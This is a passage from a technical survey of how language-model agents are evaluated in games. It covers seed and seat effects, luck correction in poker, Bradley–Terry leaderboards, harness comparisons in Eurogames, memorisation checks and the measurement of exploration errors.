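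Evaluators who have more than k runs of a task can use every possible group of k runs to estimate how often an agent would win all k attempts or at least one of them. For example, ten runs with five wins contain 120 groups of three. Ten of those groups contain only wins and ten contain only losses, so the agent has an estimated 8.3% chance of winning all three attempts and a 91.7% chance of winning at least one.

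### What fixing the seed does

Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, measured how much the choice of seed affects who wins in 15 tabletop games. For each game, they chose 200 seeds and had copies of the same search program play each seed 1,000 times. They compared the first player's win rate across seeds.

This table shows the gap in the first player's win rate between the luckiest and unluckiest seeds, ignoring the most extreme 5%:

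| Game | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 6 points |
| Dominion | 27 points |
| Catan | 51 points |
| Hearts | 52 points |
| Poker | 99 points |

Connect 4 has no random events, so its 6-point gap is just the variation you would expect from 1,000 games. In this version of poker, the players had so few chips that a game often lasted only a hand or two, and some deals were impossible to lose.

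Goodman and colleagues prove that the usual margin-of-error formula for win rates works even in games with a lot of luck, as long as every game uses a new seed. Suppose the first player wins 90% of the time on half the seeds and 10% on the other half. Before anyone knows the seed, the chance of winning is 50%, and the result varies exactly as much as a coin flip. Luck makes comparisons harder mainly because it pulls the better player's win rate towards 50%, and small advantages take many games to detect.

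The formula fails if researchers reuse a few seeds and treat every game as independent. Here are the margins for 1,000 games between evenly matched players, using the same 90% and 10% seeds:

| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| A new seed for every game | ±3.1 points |
| 10 seeds with 100 games on each, always in the same seats | ±25 points |
| 500 seeds, each played twice with the seats swapped | ±1.9 points |

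With only ten seeds, the result depends mostly on how many of them happen to be lucky, and replaying the same ten doesn't change that. Playing each seed twice, with the players swapping sides, cancels out much of the luck because each player gets the lucky side once.

Most real games gain less from pairing than this example does. Goodman and colleagues calculated the benefit for 11 games and found a large one only in poker, where pairing cut the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113. Researchers would therefore need less than half as many poker games for the same precision. In the other ten games, pairing narrowed the 95% interval for 1,000 games by at most 0.6 points, from a full width of about 6 points.

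Pairing leaves some luck in place because the model's replies still vary. A small set of seeds may also favour a particular way of playing. As the players were given more time to think, the first player's results improved and then worsened, or the reverse, on 16% of the poker seeds and 17% of the Dominion seeds. Chance would produce this pattern on only about 2% of seeds. The pattern may arise because a poor decision, such as betting on a mediocre hand, can turn out to be right against the opponent's particular cards.

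Seeds mattered more when the players were better, because a player who moves at random wastes good cards. In Catan, the choice of seed made no difference to random players. As language models improve, the luck of the deal may therefore decide more of their games, which would make pairing more useful.

### Seats and random players

Moving first can be a large advantage even in games without dice or cards. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. An agent that always moved first would look clearly better than an equally strong opponent.

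Evaluators can balance the advantage of a seat by having each agent play the same number of games in each one. However, the overall win rate can hide how an agent plays in a particular seat. An agent that wins 95% of its games when moving first and 15% when moving second averages 55%, the same as one that wins 55% in both seats, so it makes sense to report results for each seat too. Playing every seating order is impractical in games with many players, since eight players can sit in 40,320 different orders, so researchers usually assign seats at random.

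Researchers can check whether the opponents are weak by testing a player that picks legal moves at random against them in the same harness. If the random player wins 40% of its games, an agent that wins 50% has achieved little. The number of players also matters. In a game between four equally skilled players, each wins 25% of the time, so a 40% win rate would be good.

A random player sets a very low standard. An agent can beat one with a few simple habits, or by avoiding forfeits, as in ChessArena. A player that follows a simple rule, one a sensible beginner might use, is usually a better baseline for testing whether the agent can plan.

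### Resampling whole games

A large number of actions may come from only a few games. Suppose an agent plays ten games with 200 actions in each, and 70% of its actions are valid. Actions within a game are not independent, because they share the same map, opponent and earlier mistakes. Treating all 2,000 as independent would give a margin of error of ±2 points, but if the valid share ranges from about 50% to 90% across games, the true margin is closer to ±7 points.

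Bootstrapping is a simple way to account for this. A program draws ten games at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After doing this 1,000 times, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval. It has to draw whole games, because drawing individual commands would bring back the assumption that commands are independent. With paired seeds, it should draw whole pairs.

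Bootstrapping can't make up for a very small sample. GPT-4o won all four of its StarCraft II games in *Orak*, so every resample would also contain four wins, and the bootstrap interval for its win rate would run from 100% to 100%. An exact binomial interval runs from 40% to 100%.

### 900,000 hands of poker

Game Arena's poker tournament combines several of these methods. Ten models played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each get two private cards, share up to five public cards and can bet all their chips at any time. Each player started every hand with chips worth 100 times the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. The models played sessions of 100 hands, and the prompt included the history of the session. After each hand, the harness revealed both players' cards so that the models could learn how their opponents played.

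Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran every session twice with the same deals, swapping the players' seats and cards. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, or 20,000 hands. With 45 pairs, that makes 900,000 hands in total and about 180,000 per model. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole sessions:

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
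| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 was clearly the best in this group, but the order of o3 and Grok 4 is uncertain. Even with this much data, the margins of error are around 7 big blinds, which implies that GPT-5.2's result in a single session typically varied by about 150 big blinds, roughly three times its average winnings. An earlier language-model tournament had about 3,800 hands per model. With that many hands, the margin would have been about ±48 big blinds, as large as GPT-5.2's whole advantage.

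Average winnings can also depend heavily on a few opponents. Grok 4 came third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and large wins against weak players raised its average. A model that beat most opponents by small margins could rank below it.

After a second illegal action, the harness checks or folds for the model by default. This keeps the game going, but the chip count doesn't show which losses came from invalid actions. How much a model loses from an error also depends on its cards, since folding a bad hand is often the right decision anyway, while folding a very good one may give up a large pot. The paper doesn't report how often the harness used this default, so the results don't show how much each model lost this way.

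An agent that took only illegal actions could still avoid last place in this tournament. It would lose half a big blind when it posted the smaller forced bet and at most one when it posted the larger, for an average loss of no more than 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 95 per 100 hands, so it would have done better by folding at every opportunity.

Mirrored deals reduced uncertainty less in a later Game Arena tournament than in the short poker games from *Seeding for Success*. Plomecka and colleagues found that accounting for the mirrored pairs made the tournament's poker intervals 10% narrower, so about 19% fewer sessions would give the same precision. The reduction was probably smaller because a session of 100 hands already averages out much of the luck in the deals.

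### Correcting each hand for luck

Mirrored deals don't work against human professionals who would remember the cards, and playing more hands may take too long. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Claudico, a poker program that played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was still of borderline statistical significance.

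Their method, AIVAT, estimates how much luck affected each hand and corrects the result. It uses control variates, which are quantities that vary with luck and whose average is known. In poker, a program can calculate the chance of every card that might come next, so it can compare the card that came with the average over all of them:

- Corrected result = actual result + average value before the card − value after the card

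Suppose two players have each bet 100 chips with one card to come, and player A has an 80% chance of winning. A will win 60 chips on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). The corrected result is 100 + 60 − 100 = 60 if A wins and −100 + 60 + 100 = 60 if A loses, so the last card no longer affects A's score.

The corrected results are still right on average if the estimated values are wrong. Suppose the program values a good last card at 50 chips and a bad one at −50, so its average estimate before the card is 30. A's corrected result is 80 after a good card and −20 after a bad one, which still averages 60 (0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20). Poor estimates leave more luck in the score, but they don't favour either player.

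AIVAT applies the same correction to an agent's own random choices, such as bluffing a third of the time with a certain hand. It also accounts for the other private cards the agent might have held. The opponent couldn't see the agent's cards and would have bet the same way, so one hand provides information about many. Burch and colleagues found that this can cut the number of hands needed more than tenfold. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a 68% reduction in the standard deviation in a test with a million hands, which also cuts the number of hands needed to about a tenth.

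To correct for an agent's choices, AIVAT needs the probability of every action the agent might have taken. A poker program can usually provide these probabilities, but a language model writes out its reasoning and then names an action, so researchers would have to query it many times in the same position to estimate them. Without them, AIVAT can correct only for the cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) cites an earlier result in which the card-only version reduced the standard deviation by up to 23% in heads-up no-limit poker. With a reduction of that size, researchers would need about 40% fewer hands for the same precision, compared with about 90% fewer for the full method.

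Researchers must also choose the value estimates before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why, using 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. By adjusting the estimates to fit the data, they made every player appear to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also produce overwhelming statistical evidence that any given player had won or that the same player had lost. The original Pluribus analysis did not have this flaw.

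### Separating role from skill in Werewolf

In Werewolf, the role a player is randomly assigned can matter more than the luck of the cards. Game Arena's version has two Werewolves, who secretly eliminate players at night. The other six players try to identify them and vote them out during the day. Two of those six have special powers: the Seer can learn another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect somebody from the Werewolves.

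Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first checked the rules by having Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles. Under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of 500 games. They had an easy strategy: the Seer revealed their role immediately, and the Doctor protected the Seer every night. The researchers banned the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and made three other changes, which together reduced the villagers' win rate to 57%.

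A model's win rate depends on which side it plays for. Suppose two equally good models play under the standard rules, one on the villagers' side in 80% of its games and the other in 60%. The first would win about 64% of its games and the second about 55%. Randomly assigning sides evens out this difference over thousands of games but may not over a few dozen.

The researchers start with each model's win rate in each role, then set up a hypothetical contest among three players. Two players each choose a model, trying to pick one with a higher win rate than the other's in the selected role. The third chooses the role, trying to make the difference between the two win rates as large as possible. The researchers then calculate a mix of choices from which no player would want to deviate. A model's rating is its win rate minus an opposing model's, averaged over this mix.

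The method gives more weight to roles that separate the models than to roles in which they all do about equally well, and less weight to differences that could easily be noise. Its main advantage is that it shows where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, did badly as the Seer, perhaps because it struggled to share what it knew without attracting suspicion.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of eight models with a rating of 0.10% (95% interval −0.01% to 0.21%), followed by Gemini 3 Flash at −0.36%. GPT-5 mini was last at −6.78%. Simpler rating methods put the models in the same order, so correcting for roles didn't change the ranking over the full 31,472 games. Smaller samples were less reliable. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, while the full set contained none.

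### Bradley–Terry ratings

Tournaments need a way to combine results from many pairs of players, some of whom may never have met. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength γ and assumes that:

- Probability that A beats B = γ(A) ÷ (γ(A) + γ(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their games. If B is also three times as strong as C, A is nine times as strong as C and should beat C 90% of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results. It then usually converts each strength γ to the Elo scale with the formula 400 × log₁₀(γ), so a player three times as strong as another is rated 191 points higher.

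The zero point is arbitrary because the formula depends only on ratios. Game Arena's chess leaderboard sets the weakest model to zero, so removing that model would change every rating even though no model played differently. Ratings from two tournaments are therefore comparable only if some players took part in both or researchers tested both groups against a common opponent.

The model also assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A reliably beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three could get the same rating, which would wrongly predict that every game between them is even. Draws usually count as half a win.

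### Playing fewer one-sided matches

A full tournament wastes many games on pairs with an obvious winner. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, the data science platform that hosts Game Arena, described a scheduler that reduces the number of games such pairs play. It periodically fits Bradley–Terry ratings for each game and estimates the confidence that one model in a pair is stronger than the other. The pair keeps its full quota of games at up to 95% confidence, and the quota shrinks as confidence rises further. A pair with a quota of 100 would play 78 games at 98% confidence and 48 at 99%, unless it had already played more.

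Across 39 models and ten games, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a reduction of 61.7%. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that this cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Closely matched pairs played nearly their full quota, while pairs separated by at least 500 rating points played about 16% of it.

The scheduler also wrongly treated related results as independent. In two of the games, each match has two copies of one model play two copies of another, and the scheduler counted this as four results, so it reached high confidence too soon. In simulations of one of these games, the error raised the share of confident rankings that were wrong from 0.26% to 1.68%. The saving was still 61.9% in the eight unaffected games, so the error doesn't account for the overall saving.

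To check whether skipping games changed the rankings, the researchers replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games. The scheduler used only 1,462 of those games and put 98.9% of model pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Dividing the same number of games equally between all pairs gave 97.9%. The scheduler's ratings were no closer to the full tournament's than those from equal division, so in chess, the only game this check covered, it is more useful for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them.

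The unified leaderboard combines all ten games, giving each the same total weight so that games with more matches don't dominate:

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 69 to 86 |

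Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, which gives it an expected score of about 59% in a match between them. The data are sufficient to distinguish 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs ranked next to each other, so many exact ranks are uncertain.

The intervals account for the limited number of matches, but not for how much a model's strength varies between games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in chess, checkers and several other games but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. None of the top three models had played poker, so their ratings are based on nine games. Combining the games by different rules left at least four of the top five unchanged, which is good evidence that the top of the table doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

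### What a ranking leaves unexplained

A large, balanced tournament is good evidence that one agent is stronger than another in the games they played, under the same harness. It doesn't show that either plays well, because all the players may be weak. It also doesn't show what the stronger agent does better.

The harness can account for a large share of a rating. Eight models on the unified leaderboard gained between 21 and 101 points when they re-entered with an updated harness. Over the same period, the ratings of the 15 models with unchanged entries moved by between −27 and +19 points. With the update, Claude Opus 4.6 gained more points than the gap between first and third place.

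Statistics about how the models play don't establish whether their results come from skill or luck either. In Game Arena's poker, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both raised with more than 90% of their hands when they acted first, yet GPT-5.2 had the best result and GPT-5 mini the worst. Aggressive opening can't explain that difference, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models' later decisions mattered more.

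Plomecka and colleagues try to describe the models' strengths with skill profiles. They asked 15 volunteers interested in games research to rate how much each game requires planning, spatial reasoning, social reasoning and three other skills. A model scores high on planning if it does well in games rated as requiring planning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first release, but Opus scored higher on planning and Sol on social reasoning. Opus won 54 of their 68 matches in four board games, while Sol won 118 of 200 in poker.

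But Sol also won all eight of their chess matches, and the volunteers had rated chess as the game that demands the most planning, so better planning can't fully explain why Opus won at the other board games. The profile only summarizes where each model wins. The cause could be something more specific, such as familiarity with a game or how long the model reasons about each move. Opus used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it dominated, but about the same number in chess. Researchers could test whether longer reasoning explains the wins by replaying the matches from the same positions with the same reasoning limit for both models.

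## Whether a score reflects the model, the interface or the game

Replaying matches with equal reasoning limits would change only one part of the agent. Researchers can test the harness's effect in the same way, by having one model play from the same starting positions under two harnesses. To check how much a result depends on the game, they can have the same agents play several games and compare the rankings.

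### Ten board games with a list of legal actions

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called DECE that does both. It uses ten Eurogames, strategy board games in which players build long-term investments, compete for shared resources and can score in several ways. In Splendor, for example, each card a player buys makes later cards cheaper.

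DECE gives the agent a list of legal actions, and the agent replies with the identifier of one. The agents therefore differ mainly in which legal action they choose, as in chess tests that list the moves.

Each of the 12 competitors pairs one of nine models with one of four harnesses. The harnesses differ in their tools and in how they manage the conversation history. The main tournament had 480 three-player matches, 48 per game. Each competitor played every game 12 times, four times in each seat.

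The score for a match is the share of opponents the player finished ahead of, with half credit for ties, so coming second of three scores 50%. Averages over the ten games ranged from 16.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 75.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three models competed under two harnesses each:

| Model | With OpenCode | With another harness | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.3% | 70.2% (Qwen Code) | +11.9 (3.2 to 20.5) |
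| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2% | 60.4% (DSH) | +6.3 (−3.6 to 16.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6% | 75.4% (Codex) | −0.2 (−9.3 to 8.6) |

Only the difference for Qwen3.8-Max is clearly larger than chance would explain. At standard prices, that model cost about $48 per match with Qwen Code and $15 with OpenCode. The comparison is also imperfect because the two versions of each model faced different opponents.

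### The same seeds and seats under two harnesses

Two smaller studies avoid that problem. Both use Splendor and 7 Wonders, and both test two models with each of two harnesses. A scenario fixes the seed, the seat and the two opponents, and each of the four combinations of model and harness plays it once. The first study has nine scenarios per game (72 matches) and the second has six (48 matches).

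| Study | Game | Model | OpenCode | Qwen Code | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Splendor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0% | 55.6% | +5.6 (−38.9 to 44.4) |
| First | Splendor | Qwen3.8-Flash | 38.9% | 55.6% | +16.7 (−16.7 to 50.0) |
| First | 7 Wonders | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% | 61.1% | −5.6 (−38.9 to 27.8) |
| First | 7 Wonders | Qwen3.8-Flash | 27.8% | 72.2% | +44.4 (11.1 to 77.8) |
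| Second | Splendor | Qwen3.8-Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | +8.3 (−25.0 to 41.7) |
| Second | Splendor | Qwen3.8-Max | 33.3% | 91.7% | +58.3 (50.0 to 75.0) |
| Second | 7 Wonders | Qwen3.8-Flash | 16.7% | 33.3% | +16.7 (−25.0 to 58.3) |
| Second | 7 Wonders | Qwen3.8-Max | 75.0% | 83.3% | +8.3 (−25.0 to 50.0) |

In the first study, which model scored higher depended on the harness. Averaged over both games, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 33.3% under OpenCode and 63.9% under Qwen Code, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 58.3% under both. Perhaps Qwen models work best in software designed for them. But the 30.6-point difference between the two models' gains has an interval from −5.6 to 69.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

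The largest gain was 58.3 points, for Qwen3.8-Max in Splendor, where Qwen Code did better in all six scenarios. If the harness made no difference, six changes in the same direction would happen 3.1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Adjusting for the second study's four such comparisons raises that figure to 12.5%. This is the strongest result the test can give with six scenarios, so the study was too small to establish whether the harness made a difference. In the main tournament, Qwen3.8-Max gained 20.8 points in Splendor from the same switch but lost 12.5 in 7 Wonders, so 58.3 points may well overstate the usual gain.

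With nine scenarios, the margins of error for Qwen3.8-Flash were roughly ±33 points. Narrowing them to ±10 would take about 100 scenarios per game. These studies also cannot show whether the tools, the memory or something else made the difference. To find out, researchers would have to change one part of the harness at a time.

### Do rankings carry over to another game?

To find out how much a ranking depends on the game, Zhang, Li and colleagues ranked the 12 competitors by their average score in nine games and compared this with the ranking in the tenth. They repeated this for every game and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, the formula is:

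- τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three agents rank A, B, C in one game and A, C, B in another. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

The mean τ was 0.664. On average, the other nine games correctly predicted the order of 83.9% of pairs, or about 55 of the 66 pairs among the twelve competitors. Agreement ranged from 0.49 for Splendor to 0.86 for Carcassonne.

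Some of the disagreement is noise, because each competitor played each game only 12 times. When the researchers randomly split a game's matches into two halves and ranked the competitors in each, the average τ between the two rankings was only 0.469. For Splendor it was 0.18, so the low agreement between Splendor and the other games is weak evidence that Splendor requires different skills.

Ark Nova is a more convincing exception. Its two halves agreed with a τ of 0.69, but the other nine games predicted its full ranking with a τ of only 0.60. Qwen3.8-Max with Qwen Code, for example, scored 91.7% in Carcassonne but 37.5% in Ark Nova. Averages can hide such differences. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 50.2% but scored 79.2% in Brass: Birmingham and 33.3% in Azul.

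Agreement is probably easier to achieve here than in general, because the competitors ranged from very weak to strong, which makes many pairs easy to rank, and the ten games have a lot in common. Results may carry over much less between different kinds of game. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, led Game Arena's chess rankings but came eighth of ten in its poker tournament.

### Players without a language model

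DECE also includes three simple programs, each of which played 60 matches against two language-model agents at a time:

| Player | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any legal action | 0.8% |
| Heuristic | Follows fixed preferences for each game, with 10% random choices | 10.0% |
| Tree search | Simulates up to 1,024 continuations before each decision | 44.6% |

In DECE, language models clearly choose better than chance among legal actions. The random player there has a perfect valid action ratio, but its score is equivalent to finishing ahead of one opponent in 120. Outscoring it is much better evidence of this than beating the random player in ChessArena, which won mostly by forfeit.

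Tree search is a harder standard. Its average is higher than that of five of the 12 language-model competitors, though it has the advantage of trying out moves on the game's own simulator. Its results also varied between games, from 83.3% in Brass to 0% in Wingspan. These figures are rough, with only six matches per game, but an agent that beats tree search in Wingspan has clearly achieved less than one that beats it in Brass. The test has no human players, so it doesn't show how these competitors would do against a good human.

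### Switching aids on and off

Complete harnesses differ in many ways at once, but the harness in *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has parts that researchers can switch on and off separately. An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives the detailed results for 13 models in six games, including Tetris, Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney.

Models can receive three kinds of aid. The perception aid turns the screen into text, such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory aid supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. The reasoning aid lets a model reason at length before it acts.

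The aids do different things in different games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a puzzle with one wrong push. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together. These are average scores over three runs:

| Model | Sokoban, no aids | Memory | Perception | Both | 2048, no aids | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
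| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved a lot when they no longer had to read the screen, so their low scores without aids mostly reflected poor vision. GPT-4o still scored zero with a text version of the board, so poor vision can't have been its only problem.

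In 2048, memory greatly helped GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which both scored far below a random player's 100.4 without aids and slightly above it with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing, perhaps because it already played well without help.

Across the six games, 40% of runs without aids failed to beat the random player, compared with about 13% with them. With the aids, average scores rose in all six games, and the rise was statistically significant in every game except Super Mario Bros. To compare games, Hu and colleagues also measured how far a score lay from random play:

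- Distance from random = (model's average − random player's average) ÷ standard deviation of the random player's scores

In the match-three game Candy Crush, the random player averaged 116.5 points with a standard deviation of 51.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 484 with aids, which is 7.1 standard deviations above the random average. Over four games, the average distance above random play rose from 0.75 standard deviations without aids to 3.33 with them.

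The paper concludes that the aids make it easier to tell models apart. This is true in Candy Crush, where o3 scored 106 without aids, below the random player, and 647 with them, the best result of any model. But in 2048 the aids brought the models' scores closer together, because they mainly helped the weakest models.

The standard deviation as a percentage of the average score also fell in 22 of 32 combinations of model and game. This percentage can fall simply because the average rises. In Candy Crush, o4-mini went from 111 ± 50 to 487 ± 198, so its percentage fell from 45% to 41% even though the standard deviation roughly quadrupled. Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so none is precise.

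In the memory aid, o3 writes the lessons, so a weaker model's score with memory includes advice from one of the strongest models in the test. The improvement shows that advice helps, but not that the weaker model can learn from its own mistakes.

### Memorised scripts

A model may also do well because it has seen the game's content before. Complete scripts of Ace Attorney are online, so a model could remember which evidence exposes a lying witness instead of working it out. Hu and colleagues asked 11 models to write out the evidence and testimony from two of the game's cases, then compared the results with the real scripts. Models whose text was closer to the scripts tended to score higher in the game (correlation 0.77).

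The researchers then replaced the names with labels such as "Evidence A", reworded the text, told the models to ignore what they knew about the game and required them to explain each action. Among the six models in this comparison, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant.

The paper's claim that the correlation disappeared is too strong. With six models, any correlation below about 0.81 fails the usual significance test, so 0.62 is compatible with a substantial remaining link. The original correlation is also ambiguous, because a stronger model may both remember more and reason better. A newly written case would be a better test, since no model could have memorised it.

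For Super Mario Bros., the researchers shuffled ten images from the first level and asked models to put them in order. The best model was right about 31% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. They did not test the other four games, whose boards have too many possible positions to memorise. A model may have learned general strategies for those games, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048, but most people would count that as skill.

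### What game scores have in common with other tests

Hu and colleagues also compared eight models' rankings on the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban was most closely related to mathematics and coding, Ace Attorney to language, and Tetris and 2048 to pattern-finding puzzles. A formula based on five abilities fitted the Sokoban ranking well (correlation 0.93) but fitted the rankings for 2048 (0.25) and Super Mario Bros. (0.30) poorly.

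These results are suggestive at best. The formula has six adjustable parameters and is fitted to only eight models, so it could match some rankings well by chance. Models that are good at one thing also tend to be good at others, which makes it hard to tell which ability a game requires.

Training a model on one game gives better evidence, because researchers can then test what else improves. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on a simple version of Sokoban, its success rate there rose from 11.3% to 24.2%. It also improved at rearranging blocks shown in a table, from 9.0% to 29.5%, and at finding products in a simulated online shop, from 7.0% to 19.1%. Its score on school mathematics stayed at about 89%, so what it learned carried over to some planning tasks but not to everything.

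The shopping result also shows how much the interface can matter, because changing the prompt format made more difference than training did. The untrained model succeeded 7.0% of the time when the prompt told it to write out its thoughts first, and 37.9% when it could answer directly.

### Failing to explore and failing to use what is known

Success rates don't show whether a failed agent never found what it needed or found it and didn't use it. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates these two failures. The agent moves around a grid and learns about each square only when it steps there. Some squares contain tasks, and some tasks become possible only after others are completed. The tasks have meaningless names such as "YK2A", so the agent can't guess their order from general knowledge.

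At each step, the agent gets a list of the directions it can move in. The researchers then work out what a sensible agent could be doing:

- If no known task is ready, it has to explore.
- If the final task is ready and the agent knows where it is, it should go there.
- If other known tasks are ready, it can go to one of them or keep exploring. If no reachable squares remain unexplored, it has to go to a task.

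A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square. Going round in circles also counts when the agent has several useful places to go. The test allows some backtracking, since an agent often has to leave a dead end the way it came, but taking the same path a third time without making progress is an error.

For example, suppose an agent finds task B, which requires task A, and then completes A elsewhere. It can now return to B or visit new squares without error. If it paces between two squares it already knows, the repeated steps count as both kinds of error, because it could have visited new squares or gone back to complete B. If B were the final task, the repeated steps would count only as failures to use what the agent knew, which the paper calls exploitation errors.

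Across 13 models, a straight-line fit using the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947). The same kind of fit using exploitation errors accounted for only 0.6% (R² = 0.006).

Using information may matter more than these results suggest. An agent has to find tasks before it can complete them, so one that explores badly may fail before it has much chance to misuse what it knows. Its low exploitation error would come from achieving very little, like the perfect valid action ratio of an agent that only walks a Probe around its base. The strong relation between exploration error and failure is also partly built in, because an agent that wanders until it runs out of moves both fails and makes many exploration errors.

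The link between how much models explored and how well they scored was weaker in the purchasing and scheduling tasks of *EconEvals* (2025), where it was modest and not statistically significant in four of six cases. *EconEvals* measures how much an agent explores, whereas Park and colleagues count the times it should have explored and didn't, which is probably more useful.

The diagnostic can reveal differences between agents with the same success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every game, but in the second half of their games, Gemini kept visiting new squares on its way to a goal, while Claude tended to go straight there through squares it already knew. The difference didn't matter on these maps, but it might on a larger one where unexplored squares contained something useful.

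How a model explores can suggest what to fix. A prompt that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while one that told it to prioritise known tasks lowered it to 50%. The same advice wouldn't suit every model or task. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) had five models choose which laboratory samples to test. Three spent most of their budget re-testing samples, while another trusted single readings too readily. Training can also make a model explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-4B for completing tasks reduced the share of key places and features it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%.

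The largest improvement came from the harness. Park and colleagues added a summary of the squares visited, the reachable squares not yet visited and the tasks that were ready. All of it followed from messages the agent had already received:

| Model | Success without the summary | Success with it | Exploration error without | Exploration error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% | 0.172 | 0.030 |
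| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% | 0.297 | 0.053 |

Both models could evidently plan a route once a program kept track of the map for them, so their low scores without the summary mostly reflect trouble keeping records.

The benefit varies between models. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents search a hidden picture piece by piece. A grid map cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's share of repeat visits from 16.3% to 6.1% on the first level. But 46.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's visits on the second level were repeats, even with the map.

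### Writing a program that plays

In all these tests, the model chooses actions during the game. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) instead gives each model one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++ for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. During that hour, the model can compile the bot, run practice games against other bots and read the results. The bot then plays without the model's help.

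Nine models each wrote five bots, and each bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall win rate, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest bots written by people. Those three bots took far more than an hour's work, so the result leaves open whether models could match them with more time. Scores on this test still have plenty of room to improve, unlike scores against the built-in player.

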